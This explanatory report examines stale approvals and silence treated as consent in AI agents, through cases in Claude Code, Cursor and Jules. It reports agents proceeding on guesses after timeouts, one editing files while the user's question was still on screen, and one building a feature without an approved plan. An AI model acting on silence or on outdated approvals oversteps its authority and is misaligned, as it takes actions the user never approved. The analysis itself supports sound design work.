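# Stale approvals and silence as consent when AI agents wait for an answer

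## What can happen between an agent's question and its action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. A background agent does this while its user is busy with something else. For example, each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer and browser, and can keep working on a user's projects after the user has closed the chat (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for its higher-paying customers and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

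Agents of this sort still stop at certain points to consult a person. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a Dot suggests two dinners for delivery to a user who is working late. When the user picks one, the Dot pulls up the order and waits for approval before placing it. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, a guide to its agent Work, describes the same pause before the agent creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that write data need a person's approval by default, but the agent's builder can change the setting.

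An agent stops to ask because a language model can misread an instruction, or pick up a false one from a web page, and then do something nobody can undo. In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, the developer Dan Holloran (2026) therefore sorts actions by how bad a mistake would be. He would let an agent draft an email or read data without approval, but would always require approval before it moves money or deletes something.

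### Permission requests and clarifying questions

An agent may also stop because it does not know what its user wants. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build agents on Claude gives an example of each situation. Claude might need permission before deleting files, or might need to ask which database to use for a new project. The first is a permission request, in which the agent asks whether it may take one named action. The second is a clarifying question, in which the agent asks what the user wants. In both cases, the choice is a deferred decision until the person makes it.

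*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that have both paused to wait for an answer from the same person. One is writing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone determines when the day ends. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. An agent can sometimes answer such a question itself by checking old records or the project's tests. In the paper's model, an agent can keep searching while it waits and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

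An agent cannot settle a permission request by finding more information. Even if it discovers that the user has approved ten similar deletions, it still has no approval for this one. A user can give approval in advance. For example, Anthropic lets a developer offer an "approve and remember" option, which saves a rule so that matching requests skip the prompt. An agent that carries on without an answer is therefore guessing if it asked a clarifying question, and acting without authority if it asked for permission. The distinction is not always sharp, because some wrong guesses do much more harm than others. A wrong time zone in a draft report means an hour of rework, while a wrong guess about discounts loses the shop money on every sale once the checkout goes live.

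Software does not always handle the two separately. In Anthropic's toolkit, both reach the developer's application through a single function, which halts the agent until the application responds. The application can tell them apart, but a timer on that function would apply to both unless the developer wrote code to treat them differently. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report what they are doing, has separate labels for tasks that need input, need further authorisation, are waiting for a person's approval, or have exceeded their maximum duration.

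These pauses are common. The Decoder reports that, in a study by Anthropic, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it on complex tasks.

### The five moments of a deferred decision

Five things happen in an ordinary deferred decision, in this order:

1. The agent reads the facts.
2. The agent asks.
3. The person answers.
4. The agent acts.
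5. The effect lands.

When the user is at the keyboard, all five can happen within a minute, so there is little reason to tell them apart. With a background agent, the answer may come hours or days after the question.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system for agents inside companies that saves a complete copy of the proposed action, including the tool, its settings and the items it refers to. The system sends a request to the approver and suspends that line of work, leaving the agent free to do other tasks. When the approver says yes, the system loads the saved copy and resumes exactly where it stopped. This protects the user against an agent that asks about one action and then performs a slightly different one, but it doesn't stop circumstances from changing while the request is pending.

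A stale approval is a real yes that no longer fits the facts when the agent acts on it. The facts can change between the first moment, when the agent reads them, and the fourth, when it acts on them. They can change before the person sees the question, so an approval can already be stale when the person gives it.

Silence as consent means treating the lack of an answer as a yes. It happens in the gap between asking and answering, when the system acts although the person has not answered and may never answer.

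The gap between an action and its effect is usually short, but an agent that sends a command and hears nothing back does not know whether the command took effect. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) requires the agent to mark the outcome as unknown and check what happened before sending anything again. This matters because, as Holloran points out, a retry, a double-click or a crash at the wrong point can carry out one approval twice.

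### One folder, two endings

Suppose an agent asks its user on Friday at 17:00 whether it may delete the 312 files in a folder nobody has used for 90 days. The user has left for the weekend. On Saturday a colleague adds 40 files to the folder. On Monday at 09:00, 64 hours after the agent asked, the user reads the message and says yes. The agent deletes all 352 files now in the folder.

Nobody was obviously careless. The message was accurate when the agent sent it, and the user gave a sensible answer to the question on the screen. A saved copy of the action would not have helped if it recorded only the folder's name, which was the same on Monday as on Friday.

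The change in the number of files is easier to notice than the fact that the reason for deleting them has gone, because somebody used the folder on Saturday. If the agent had deleted only the original 312 files, it would have spared the colleague's new work but might still have deleted older files that the colleague had come back for. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), which proposes a way of checking agents' work against what people approved, has a clearer example. A person approves the payment of an invoice, and the vendor is blocked before the money goes out. The payment should not go through, even though the invoice has not changed. Holloran points out that the approver's own role can also change while the request is in the queue, so the person who said yes may no longer have the right to do the thing themselves.

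Programmers have long called this fault a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if the check still held.

The standard reference is MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. In one of its examples, which is similar to the folder example, a program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker puts a different file under that name. MITRE suggests, among other measures, shortening the time between check and use, and locking the resource before checking it so that nothing can alter it.

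Neither carries over easily to a question that waits for a person. MITRE measures the gap in processor cycles, but here it lasts a weekend, and locking the folder from Friday to Monday would have kept the colleague from saving any work. The damage can also happen without an attacker. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) illustrates stale approval with a team's spending limit. One request goes to a person for review when the team has spent nine credits, and while it waits, a second request goes through and uses up budget. Approving the first request would have been correct when the review began, but is wrong by the time the approval arrives. The system in that example checks the budget again and denies the request. Agents also make this error when no person is involved, and the remedies so far are partial. The abstract reprinted in Schneier's *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use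 Attacks Against LLMs* (2025) reports reducing the error's rate only from 12% to 8%.

Some defences suit slow answers better. An expiry is a set time after which an approval, or a request for one, no longer counts. Just before the agent acts, a re-check tests whether the facts behind the approval still hold. Binding ties an approval to one exact action and one version of the facts, so that a change to either cancels it. With a 24-hour expiry, the agent's request would have lapsed on Saturday afternoon. A re-check on Monday morning would have counted 352 files instead of the 312 mentioned in the question.

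In another version of the example, the agent again asks on Friday at 17:00, but the system has a timer and proceeds if nobody answers within an hour. At 18:00 the agent deletes the files, although nobody has read the question.

| Moment | The user answers on Monday | A one-hour timer proceeds on silence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the facts | Friday 17:00: 312 files, unused for 90 days | Friday 17:00: 312 files, unused for 90 days |
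| The agent asks | Friday 17:00 | Friday 17:00 |
| The person answers | Monday 09:00: yes | Never |
| The agent acts | Monday 09:00 | Friday 18:00 |
| The effect lands | 352 files gone | 312 files gone |

In the right-hand column, the user never made a decision. Their silence might have meant "go ahead", but they might just as easily have been away. Stale approval was not the problem, because the facts were still true after an hour and the colleague's 40 files did not yet exist.

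Changing the timer's length does not solve the problem. A one-minute timer keeps the facts fresh but gives the user almost no chance to object. A 48-hour timer gives the user more of a chance, but it runs out on Sunday at 17:00, when the agent would delete 352 files even though nobody had read the question. The agent would then be both relying on stale facts and treating silence as consent.

### What a system can do when no answer comes

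A timeout is the moment a system stops waiting for an answer. The timeout default is what the system does next, and there are four options.

- The system can proceed. The work keeps moving, and the cost falls on every user who would have said no, which is a heavy cost if nobody can reverse the action. Claude Code has had a 60-second timer of this kind.
- It can refuse. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a worked example from a company that makes software for long-running processes, cancels a risky action if approval does not arrive in time. A user who would have said yes comes back to find the work undone. For the folder that means a little wasted disk space, but for a bill due on Sunday it could mean a late fee.
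- It can keep the task paused, so that the user can still answer later. Nothing goes wrong straight away. The task stands still, though, along with whatever depends on it, and the facts behind the question get older.
- It can ask someone else. Cloudflare, whose sample code for developers sets a limit of seven days on an approval, suggests either escalating the request at that point or rejecting it automatically. Escalation takes up a second person's time, and that person may know less about the folder than the first, or may be away too.

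Keeping the task paused can seem safe, but the task may never resume. AgentField, a maker of agent software, describes an agent that handles 500 insurance claims a day and needs a person's decision on a $2 million claim. If the program holds its place in the computer's memory, other claims can queue behind it while a reviewer takes six hours to answer, and a restart erases the agent's analysis. Engineers can now avoid both problems. Temporal's example agent uses no computing power while it waits, for days if necessary, and Anthropic lets the waiting program shut down and resume later from a saved session. It is harder to fix AgentField's remaining problem, in which the reviewer goes on holiday and the claim stays pending for ever.

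Wang and colleagues model the penalty for waiting. Each task has a delay weight, *w*, which the task's owner incurs for each period the task is unfinished. The model also adds a penalty for each search the agent makes, for each question, because it interrupts somebody, and for each answer, because it takes up the person's time. The person is available in any given period with probability *a* and can answer only one question per period. If no other questions are waiting, a question therefore waits 1/*a* periods on average, and the delay penalty is *w*/*a* if the agent has nothing else to do on the task. If the periods are hours and the person is available in one hour out of ten, the average wait is ten hours and the delay penalty is 10*w*. This penalty grows without limit as *a* falls towards zero. When several agents share one person, their questions also queue behind one another.

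Even this probably understates the harm of waiting. Wang and colleagues assume that answers are correct whenever they arrive. That is reasonable for a study of timing, but it treats a yes on Monday and a yes on Friday as equally good, which they were not in the folder example. The longer a permission request stays open, the more likely it is that something behind it has changed. A system that waits indefinitely and then acts on whatever answer it gets therefore goes through the whole delay and may still act on an approval that is badly out of date.

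A system that never waits has the opposite problem, since it acts without knowing what the user would have said. Designers of background agents therefore have to decide under what conditions a late answer, or no answer, authorises an action.

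## Claude Code's 60-second timer

For about two days in July 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, continued working whenever a user left one of its questions unanswered for 60 seconds. Anthropic had turned the timer on for all users without announcing it. The timer applied only to clarifying questions, not permission requests, but many users still saw it as the loss of a safeguard.

### From version 2.1.198 to version 2.1.200

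Claude Code asks its user clarifying questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion, which opens a dialog with several options. Anthropic added the timer in version 2.1.198, on 1 July. The release notes, *v2.1.198*, list more than thirty changes, down to how a double-click selects a web address, but do not mention the timer.

The new program files did contain traces of the timer, though an ordinary user would have had no reason to look there. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), a page that compares each release with the one before, recorded new environment variables (values that a program reads from the operating system) for "AFK" ("away from keyboard") countdowns and timeouts.

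On 2 July Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour as issue 73125 on GitHub, the site where Anthropic publishes Claude Code's releases and takes bug reports. Within an hour another user found that the variable `CLAUDE_AFK_TIMEOUT_MS` controlled the timer, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*. The settings menu had no option for it at that point. Anthropic released version 2.1.199 the same day, with the timer still running and still missing from the release notes. The issue eventually drew 143 comments and 384 thumbs-up.

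According to Anthropic's Claude Code changelog (2026), the reversal came on 3 July. From version 2.1.200, question dialogs "no longer auto-continue by default", and users who want a timer have to switch it on. The change came one day after Nogin's report, although nocode.tech gives the gap as two days.

On 17 July, the developer Olaf Alders (2026) published *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature*, an analysis based on comparing the program's compressed code across versions. Nocode.tech took its description of the mechanism from him.

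### What happened during the 60 seconds

The timer ran while a question was on screen without a response. For the first 40 seconds, the dialog looked like any other question. A countdown appeared for the last 20 seconds, but a user who was in another window or running several agents could easily miss it.

At 60 seconds, the tool sent the model a message in place of an answer. The message stated that nobody had responded and that the user might be away, and it ended with the instruction "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far."

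A minute without a response is weak evidence that somebody has left. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) is by a developer who was at the keyboard, considering which approach to choose, when Claude Code chose one and started on it. This happened three times in a day. The post is from 9 July, nearly a week after Anthropic turned the timer off by default, so the developer was probably still running an older version.

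The message to the model was at least accurate. A model that is told it has had no answer can pick the more cautious option, or mention in its summary that it guessed. If the software instead reports the silence as the user's decision to skip the question, the model has no reason to do either. A bug report on the forum of Cursor, a rival tool, describes this fault. On 8 July, Anthropic addressed a related confusion by changing the notifications that background tasks send to the model so that they state that no human input has occurred. Without that statement, agents could act on approvals that nobody had given.

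The instruction for Claude to use its best judgment was harder to defend. On 28 May, about five weeks before the timer appeared, Anthropic had announced that Claude would ask multiple-choice questions only for decisions "it genuinely cannot make itself". If that change worked as intended, the timer left Claude to make decisions for which its judgment was not enough.

A partly completed answer can mislead an agent more than no answer would, because the agent has good reason to trust it. One dialog can contain several questions, and if the user answered one and then stepped away, the timeout submitted that answer and left the model to guess the rest. Suppose an agent asks which of three old databases to keep, and the user ticks one and goes to check what is in the other two. A minute later the agent receives a list with one name on it, and the user seems to have decided to give up the other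 two.

Accounts differ on how Claude Code chooses an option when the timer runs out. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting*, wrote on 5 July that it adopts whichever option is preselected in the dialog, which would let users know in advance what will happen if they don't answer. In nocode.tech's account, the model decides for itself, so users can't know in advance which option it will choose.

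When the timer runs out, Claude Code submits "whatever options you had already selected", according to Anthropic's *settings reference*. This means the user's own selections, not a suggestion made by the software. The page does not cover what happens if the user has selected nothing, but a notice quoted in a later fault report reads "continued without an answer", so the choice is presumably left to the model. There is no sign that the behaviour changed between versions, since nocode.tech's description of partial answers in 2.1.198 fits the current rule. Tsukuboshi's article cites the same settings page, but its English text is a machine translation, which may have turned "already selected" into "preselected".

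### How a question becomes a safety gate

The timer never answered a permission request, so the nocode.tech headline about "auto-approved actions" is misleading. When the timer ran out, Claude Code guessed what the user wanted, then acted within the permissions the user had already given. The exemption for permission requests protected people who had kept permission prompts on. If Claude Code had guessed wrong about which server to update, it would still have had to ask them before running the command.

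But people have an understandable reason to turn those prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of them. After enough routine approvals, people stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Some users avoid this fatigue by confining the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. Others start Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which removes the prompts, or approve particular commands in advance, including those that deploy new software.

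For example, a user of the last kind might ask Claude Code to deploy a new version of a website. The agent asks whether to send it to staging, a private copy for testing, or to production, the site that customers see. The user has already permitted both commands, so the agent can run either one without another prompt. Although the agent is asking only for a preference, answering is the user's last chance to keep unfinished work away from customers, and when the timer is running, the user has 60 seconds to do so.

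The question became a safeguard when the user removed the other stops, though nobody designed it to be one. Over time the user also learns that Claude Code pauses at important choices, and so feels able to watch it less closely. A change that looks to its designer like a small convenience then alters this user's risk without the user changing any settings.

Relying on such questions is still unwise, because the model decides when to ask them, and a model that is confident but wrong will not ask. The dialog is also an unreliable defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. One user described it as a last net against such attacks, but an agent that has accepted false instructions may have no doubt about what to do.

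Claude Code now has a better tool for the purpose. A user can write an "ask" rule that names certain actions, such as pushing code to a shared repository. Claude Code then shows a permission prompt before those actions, even in the mode that otherwise approves everything, with exceptions such as when a user's own script approves the action first. A user who knew about the timer could have written such rules or stayed at the keyboard. But Anthropic had not announced the timer, so users had no reason to do either until something went wrong.

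More people may now depend on questions in this way than in July. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode has been the starting mode for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor since version 2.1.283. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and checks whether they fit the user's request. Staging and production could both fit a request to deploy a website, so the classifier might well let either guess through.

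### The case for the timer

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's Claude Code team, who built and maintains AskUserQuestion, added the timer. After it had become optional, he explained on Hacker News that people had begun to use models differently as the models grew more capable, and that he had added the timer because many users told him questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He wrote that he had not really intended the tool as a safety gate, but now realised that it had become one for some users.

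The problem he described was real. One person in the discussion had several times left Claude Code with what should have been hours of work and returned to find that it had asked a question near the start and then stopped. Many people would rather risk a wrong guess about, say, the layout of a page than lose those hours.

Thariq apologised for the release, wrote that it "did not meet our bar", and agreed that the timer should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog from the start. Feedback inside Anthropic had been good.

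That feedback probably came from unusual users. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that Claude Tag, an agent people direct from the messaging service Slack, now lands 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering changes. People who work like that gain more from an agent that never stalls than someone who works with a single agent and thinks about each answer. They are also likely to have better ways of catching its mistakes. A Hacker News commenter made a similar point to Thariq, saying that few people outside Anthropic are as well equipped for long unsupervised runs.

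Other commenters did not accept that one engineer was to blame. They asked why no reviewer had noticed the missing changelog entry, and one suggested separate stable and beta versions so that volunteers would get such experiments first. Another complained that Anthropic had not explained why the changelog was no longer complete. The same person said that the only thing Boris Cherny of Anthropic had done in the GitHub thread was delete the words "extreme danger" from its title. Thariq did not make clear in the comment whether anyone else had reviewed the change.

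With an opt-in timer, an agent that proceeds without an answer is following the user's instruction. A user who sets a five-minute limit has told the agent in advance to decide for itself if they haven't answered by then. Users of version 2.1.198 had given no such instruction, and most of them could not have known that a limit existed.

There are also ways to restart a stalled job without answering for the user. In version 2.1.198 itself, Anthropic added notifications for background agents that need input. Later in July, it began showing how long a blocked agent had been waiting and how many agents were waiting at once. These features help a user who is nearby and has lost track of an agent, but not one who is asleep.

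A commenter on Hacker News handled longer absences by telling Claude about them, for example by saying that they were going to make dinner and that it should carry on for the next two hours. The commenter reported that this worked fairly often. It gives the agent the same freedom as a timer, but the agent doesn't have to infer the absence from a minute without typing.

### The settings since July

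The timer still exists as a setting called `askUserQuestionTimeout`. Its options are 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes and "never", which is the default. Users can change it, and an organisation can set it for its members. A project's files cannot set it, so nobody can start the timer on another person's computer by sharing code. OpenAI's Codex also has a 60-second timer, and a Hacker News commenter complained that OpenAI would not let users disable it.

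The setting may not always work as labelled. A Japanese troubleshooting guide by claudehowto (2026) relays reports of two opposite faults. One user had chosen "never", yet Claude Code continued after 200 seconds. Another had chosen 60 seconds, yet it kept waiting. The first user's computer had the old variable `CLAUDE_AFK_TIMEOUT_MS` set to 200,000 milliseconds. In July, nocode.tech had warned that this variable overrides the setting, which would explain the behaviour, but the report does not establish the cause. On 9 November Anthropic blocked programs that run Claude Code on a user's behalf from answering a question with a reply that sets `afkTimeoutMs`. Tech Dev Notes had spotted this undocumented field, another remnant of the July release, in version 2.1.198.

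Three days earlier Anthropic had added a different option for people who leave an agent unattended, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`. When it is on, Claude Code refuses any tool call that would otherwise wait for the user's permission, and the agent carries on with the rest of its task. Calls that the user's rules, the permission mode or the classifier already approve still go ahead. In auto mode the agent's turn ends after 20 refusals in a row, so that it doesn't keep trying calls it isn't allowed to make. The option is off by default, and a project's files cannot switch it on.

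This is nearly the opposite of the July timer. Silence immediately counts as a refusal, so no approval can go stale.

The option handles clarifying questions differently. It removes the AskUserQuestion tool, so the agent has to decide for itself what it would have asked the user, much as if the timer were set to zero. This is a reasonable tradeoff if the permission rules are strict, because they limit the damage a wrong guess can do. A user who combines the option with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` gains very little, because almost no calls would have waited for permission anyway and so there are almost none to refuse. Meanwhile, the agent deploying the website can no longer ask whether to use staging or production.

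## Cursor's unanswered questions reported as answers

When Claude Code's timer ran out, the model at least received a message that nobody had answered. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a worse fault for much of the first half of 2026. It could close a question that the user had left unanswered and send the agent the words "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". The agent received the same words when a user pressed the Skip button in Cursor's question dialog.

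Pressing Skip normally means that the user has seen the question and is content to let the agent choose. An agent told that the user skipped a question therefore has good reason to carry on, and it can't tell if the user has only left the room. In *Agent bypassed a question screen and began modifying files*, Dillon_Evertsen describes taking a phone call while a question was open. About ten minutes later, the agent was changing files while the question was still on the screen. It seemed to have picked the option it had recommended.

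Cursor designed version 2.4 so that an agent could keep reading files, making edits or running commands while it waited for an answer, then use the answer when it came, according to Cursor's *Subagents, Skills, and Image Generation*. Some of those edits might need undoing, but the user could still answer. With the fault, the agent carried on and the user lost the chance to correct it.

In an early report, *Addition Request consumed on AskQuestion timeout*, AndreasM1, using a version built in February, found that each abandoned question used up one of the 500 requests in a monthly plan.

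### Eight dialogs left open

The most careful evidence is in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, which the user DevinBaillie posted on Cursor's forum in spring 2026. During an overnight session, a dialog with four questions had closed as skipped after about 44 seconds. DevinBaillie then had the agent open eight more dialogs, two each of four kinds, in a single chat over about 15 hours, and logged how long each one lasted. The agent received the skip message all eight times.

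| Dialog | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions, one choice each | 2 h 35 min 29 s | 1 h 39 min 09 s |
| Two questions, one choice each | 18 min 28 s | 2 h 19 min 49 s |
| One long question | 20 min 30 s | 2 h 19 min 06 s |
| Four questions, several choices allowed | 3 h 17 min 24 s | 2 h 03 min 24 s |

The delays varied too much for a fixed timer to explain them. The longest in the test was nearly 11 times the shortest, and about 270 times the 44-second delay of the first night. The number of questions did not explain the difference either, since the two-question dialog lasted 18 minutes in one trial and well over two hours in the other. The user's absence also failed to explain it, because two dialogs closed while DevinBaillie was using the computer, and at least once the agent received the skip message while DevinBaillie was typing an answer.

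DevinBaillie also argued that Cursor could not be marking the whole program as inactive, because it would then have closed all the waiting questions together. This inference is weaker because the eight delays add up to 14 hours and 53 minutes, almost the full length of the test, so the dialogs probably ran one after another, with no others waiting to be closed. The skip that arrived mid-sentence, while Cursor's window was in use, is better evidence for the same conclusion.

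### How an empty result became a skip

DevinBaillie suspected a problem on Cursor's servers, but Cursor replied that the fault was in the connection between the servers and the editor. Little or no data may pass along that connection while a question waits, and network equipment tends to close connections that look idle. Cursor's prompts for reviewing terminal commands and file edits check for a dropped connection, but the question dialog did not. When the connection dropped, the pending question returned an empty result, which the software turned into the skip message. Cursor thought this fitted the irregular delays.

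Connections drop all the time, so the serious mistake was how the software reported the empty result. The result meant only that no answer had arrived, but the software turned it into a statement about what the user had done.

Although Cursor's staff elsewhere described this as an accident, one staff member wrote in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions* that the default of reporting a timeout as a skip was meant to suit most users. Cursor may have had a deliberate timer as well as the connection fault, or the staff member may have been describing the fault loosely. One user asking for changes saw a use for a timer when people leave an agent alone, but wanted to be able to turn it off. Another, who joined the thread that Jeremy_Taylor (2026) began with *Cursor Agent keeps skipping questions in plan mode*, sometimes had several sessions to manage and so never wanted an agent to follow its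 own recommendation without confirmation.

### Answers to a question that has closed

The fault also misled the user, because the editor left the question on the screen after the agent had moved on. Another user in DevinBaillie's thread, villepispa, would wake a sleeping computer and find a questionnaire waiting, although the agent had already gone ahead with its defaults and finished writing files. Answering the questionnaire could leave the session apparently running with nothing happening, however long the user waited.

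*askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a report from June, adds that the user's next message then sat in a queue until the user pressed Stop. Sometimes the panel cleared itself while the user was typing, and the text was permanently lost. Users could lose real work this way, because agents sometimes asked as many as ten questions at once, some of which took research to answer. Cursor suggested sending the answers again as an ordinary message, which helps only a user who knows the first attempt failed.

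Suppose an agent asks whether to keep an old database table, receives a false skip and deletes the table. An hour later the user chooses "keep" in the still-open dialog, presses Continue and closes the laptop, believing that the table is safe. If the dialog had vanished, the user would at least have wondered what had happened to the question.

### Mode switches that expire after 15 seconds

Cursor has a second prompt with a similar fault. In Plan mode, the agent is supposed to study the code and propose changes without making any. In Agent mode, it can edit files and run commands. The agent asks the user for permission to switch from Plan mode to Agent mode.

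The user has 15 seconds to respond, as Cursor's staff confirmed in *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. If the time runs out while the user is in another window, the agent receives a message that the user rejected the switch. This can happen even when the user's instructions asked for Plan mode. Desktop notifications can alert the user to the prompt but do not add time.

In *Switch Timer is useless*, a user had approved a plan and told the agent to build it. The agent asked to enter Agent mode, but the timer expired and the agent received a false rejection, followed by the order "Do not attempt to switch modes again." It stayed in Plan mode, where it couldn't edit anything.

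The same design error caused Cursor to report the unanswered question as a yes and the unanswered mode switch as a no. Each prompt had an outcome for every button but none for no response. The software therefore had to record silence as one of the button presses, and whoever wrote the prompt had in effect chosen which one. Other tools may have the same problem. In *User cancelled agent execution*, on Google's developer forum, Vansh_Chhalotre complains of repeated notices that the user had terminated the agent, despite never having pressed the button.

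A false no wasted only time for the user stuck in Plan mode. It is more dangerous when the agent is asking to enter Plan mode, because a refusal leaves the agent in a mode where it can change files without an approved plan. In *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing*, a user asks for a plan before a new feature and ignores the confirmation prompt. The prompt eventually disappears, and the agent builds the feature without a plan.

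Users can avoid the prompt by selecting Plan mode before they send a request. They can also have Cursor approve mode changes automatically, but that setting covers every change of mode, so a user who turns it on to make sure the agent enters Plan mode also lets the agent leave it without asking.

A genuine refusal, like an approval, can go stale when it no longer matches what the user wants. *Cursor cant jump automatically to build mode anymore* (ibutab, 2026) describes an agent that stayed in Plan mode when ibutab asked it to start work. Cursor's staff thought ibutab had probably once clicked "Never" or "Don't ask again" on the prompt to switch modes, after which the software silently rejected every switch. At the time, the editor had no control for undoing that choice.

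### What changed in version 3.10

The question fault took several attempts to fix. Cursor made improvements in late April, but *Questionnaire timeout falsely treated as “skipped”; multi-chat rollback affects other chats* records the same false skip in version 3.7.19. In June, a staff member told the user who had reported the askTool fault that recent versions no longer skipped questions. The user tested this by leaving one dialog untouched, typing part of an answer in another, and selecting an option in a third without pressing Continue. All three timed out. Staff promised Dillon_Evertsen a fix in version 3.8, but skizadi_yahoo still had the problem in 3.9.8 (*Problem with cursor skipping the questions*).

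Cursor eventually described a change that keeps the connection alive while a question is unanswered and keeps the question open if the connection breaks anyway. Cursor dates this behaviour to version 3.10, which Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026) lists as the stable release on 10 July. A late answer should also no longer leave the session stuck.

Cursor did not add the separate timeout message that DevinBaillie and others had asked for. Its reason was that a skip could no longer appear unless the user acted. If the agent always waits, there is no timeout to report.

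That argument depends on Cursor having found every way a question can be wrongly reported as skipped, and there was at least one more. In *Cursor thinking I skipped questions*, Robert_Babaev reports a fault in the command-line version that can occur without a dropped connection. When the model issues several questions at once, the program shows only one, rejects the rest internally and reports to the model that the user skipped them. A separate message would not have put those questions on the screen, but it would have indicated to the agent that nobody had turned them down. Such a message takes little work to add and protects against faults that the programmers have not found yet.

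There is some evidence that the main fix worked. Cursor asked DevinBaillie and villepispa to test it and ended with "If it's all fixed, no need to reply", so their silence would count as a good result whether or not they had tried it. The complaints about version 3.14.7, which Tech Dev Notes lists as a stable release from 31 July, are more informative because these users objected to the agent stopping for answers. Dan_B, in *Total non-starter*, was getting questions in every new chat, and Cursor's staff explained that the agent was waiting for input. Another user in that thread had to choose between "continue finishing", "continue finishing" and "other". Questions in the editor evidently did hold up the work by then, but the same version still falsely reported mode switches as rejected.

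A pointless question does more harm when it can stop the work indefinitely. In *Stop asking me questions! Please!*, Cursor's staff recommend a rule telling the agent never to ask questions and to make reasonable assumptions instead. They add that the rule will not always work. When it does, it also prevents questions that the user would have wanted to answer.

### The record an agent needs

An agent can respond sensibly to silence only if the software reports it as silence. The software must distinguish at least four outcomes, which call for different behaviour.

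| Outcome | What happened | What the agent should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The user chose an option or wrote a reply | Follow the answer, after checking that the facts have not changed if the wait was long |
| Declined | The user pressed Skip or Reject | After a skipped question, choose and say so in the summary; after a refused permission, leave the action undone |
| Timed out | The question was on screen for the full time limit and no answer came | Apply the timeout default the user has set; if there is none, do nothing that needed the answer |
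| Connection lost | The software cannot tell whether the user answered | Reconnect, look for an answer that did not get through, and show the same question again |

A timeout is worth separating from a failed connection, even though the agent has no answer in either case. A user whose connection failed may already have responded or be trying to, as DevinBaillie was, whereas a timeout means the user had a chance to respond. Time without a connection should not count towards a time limit, because no answer could have arrived.

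The record of each outcome should also include when the agent asked, when the question appeared on the screen, and when it closed. A missing display time would have exposed the fault in Babaev's case, because a user can't skip a question that never appeared. Yuguo (2026) proposed showing both the user and the model a countdown of the time left to answer.

Timestamps can't replace a record of whether the user skipped the question. DevinBaillie's workaround was a rule telling the agent to note the time before and after each question, ignore any skip message, ask again in an ordinary chat message and then end its turn. It worked, but it made the agent ignore real skips too. A long delay doesn't prove that a skip is false, because people sometimes press the button after an hour's thought, and the 44-second case could easily have been mistaken for a quick decision.

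The record must also be consistent. In *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a user answered a question about what the plan should cover. The agent took the answer as permission to start and asked to switch to Agent mode. It then received a message that the user had rejected the switch, followed by another that it was now in Agent mode. A record that linked each answer to its question would have shown that the user had settled the plan's scope but had not approved anything.

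The same link lets the agent handle late answers. When a question closes, the editor should remove it or mark it as closed. If an answer still arrives, the agent should compare it with what it has done since. If the two agree, nothing needs to change. If they conflict, the agent should tell the user what it did and ask whether to undo it, rather than discard the answer or reverse its work without asking. The user will need the question's original wording to understand the conflict, but Cursor version 3.16.17 hid the full question and the other options as soon as the user picked one, according to *Can't see full question that was asked after answering*.

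## Timers built in by design in Google Jules and OpenAI Codex

Google and OpenAI built timers into their coding agents on purpose, whereas Cursor's staff mostly described their false skips as an accident. Google's agent, Jules, shows the user a plan before it writes any code, but goes ahead with the plan if the user leaves and doesn't return in time. A good argument for this is that the user can usually throw away whatever Jules produces.

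### How Jules approves its own plan

A Jules user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and gives Jules access to the repository that holds the project's code. Jules copies the repository to a virtual machine (a simulated computer in the cloud), installs the software the project needs, and writes a plan. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, the plan lists the steps Jules intends to take and any assumptions it is making. The user can ask for changes in the chat or click a button to approve the plan.

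If the user navigates away, Jules automatically approves its plan when a timer runs out. Google presents this as a convenience and tells users there is "no need to babysit". It does not give the timer's length, so users can't tell how long they have to review the plan. Google's *FAQ* recommends turning on notifications, which alert users when a plan is ready.

Suppose two people each give an agent a task at noon and return at 17:00. One agent waits for approval, so its user finds a plan and no code. The other proceeds when its timer runs out, so its user finds finished code. If the plan was right, the second user is an afternoon ahead. If it was wrong, they discard the code and correct the plan, which leaves them roughly where the first user is. They may also correct it better, since some faults in a plan are hard to see until somebody has built it.

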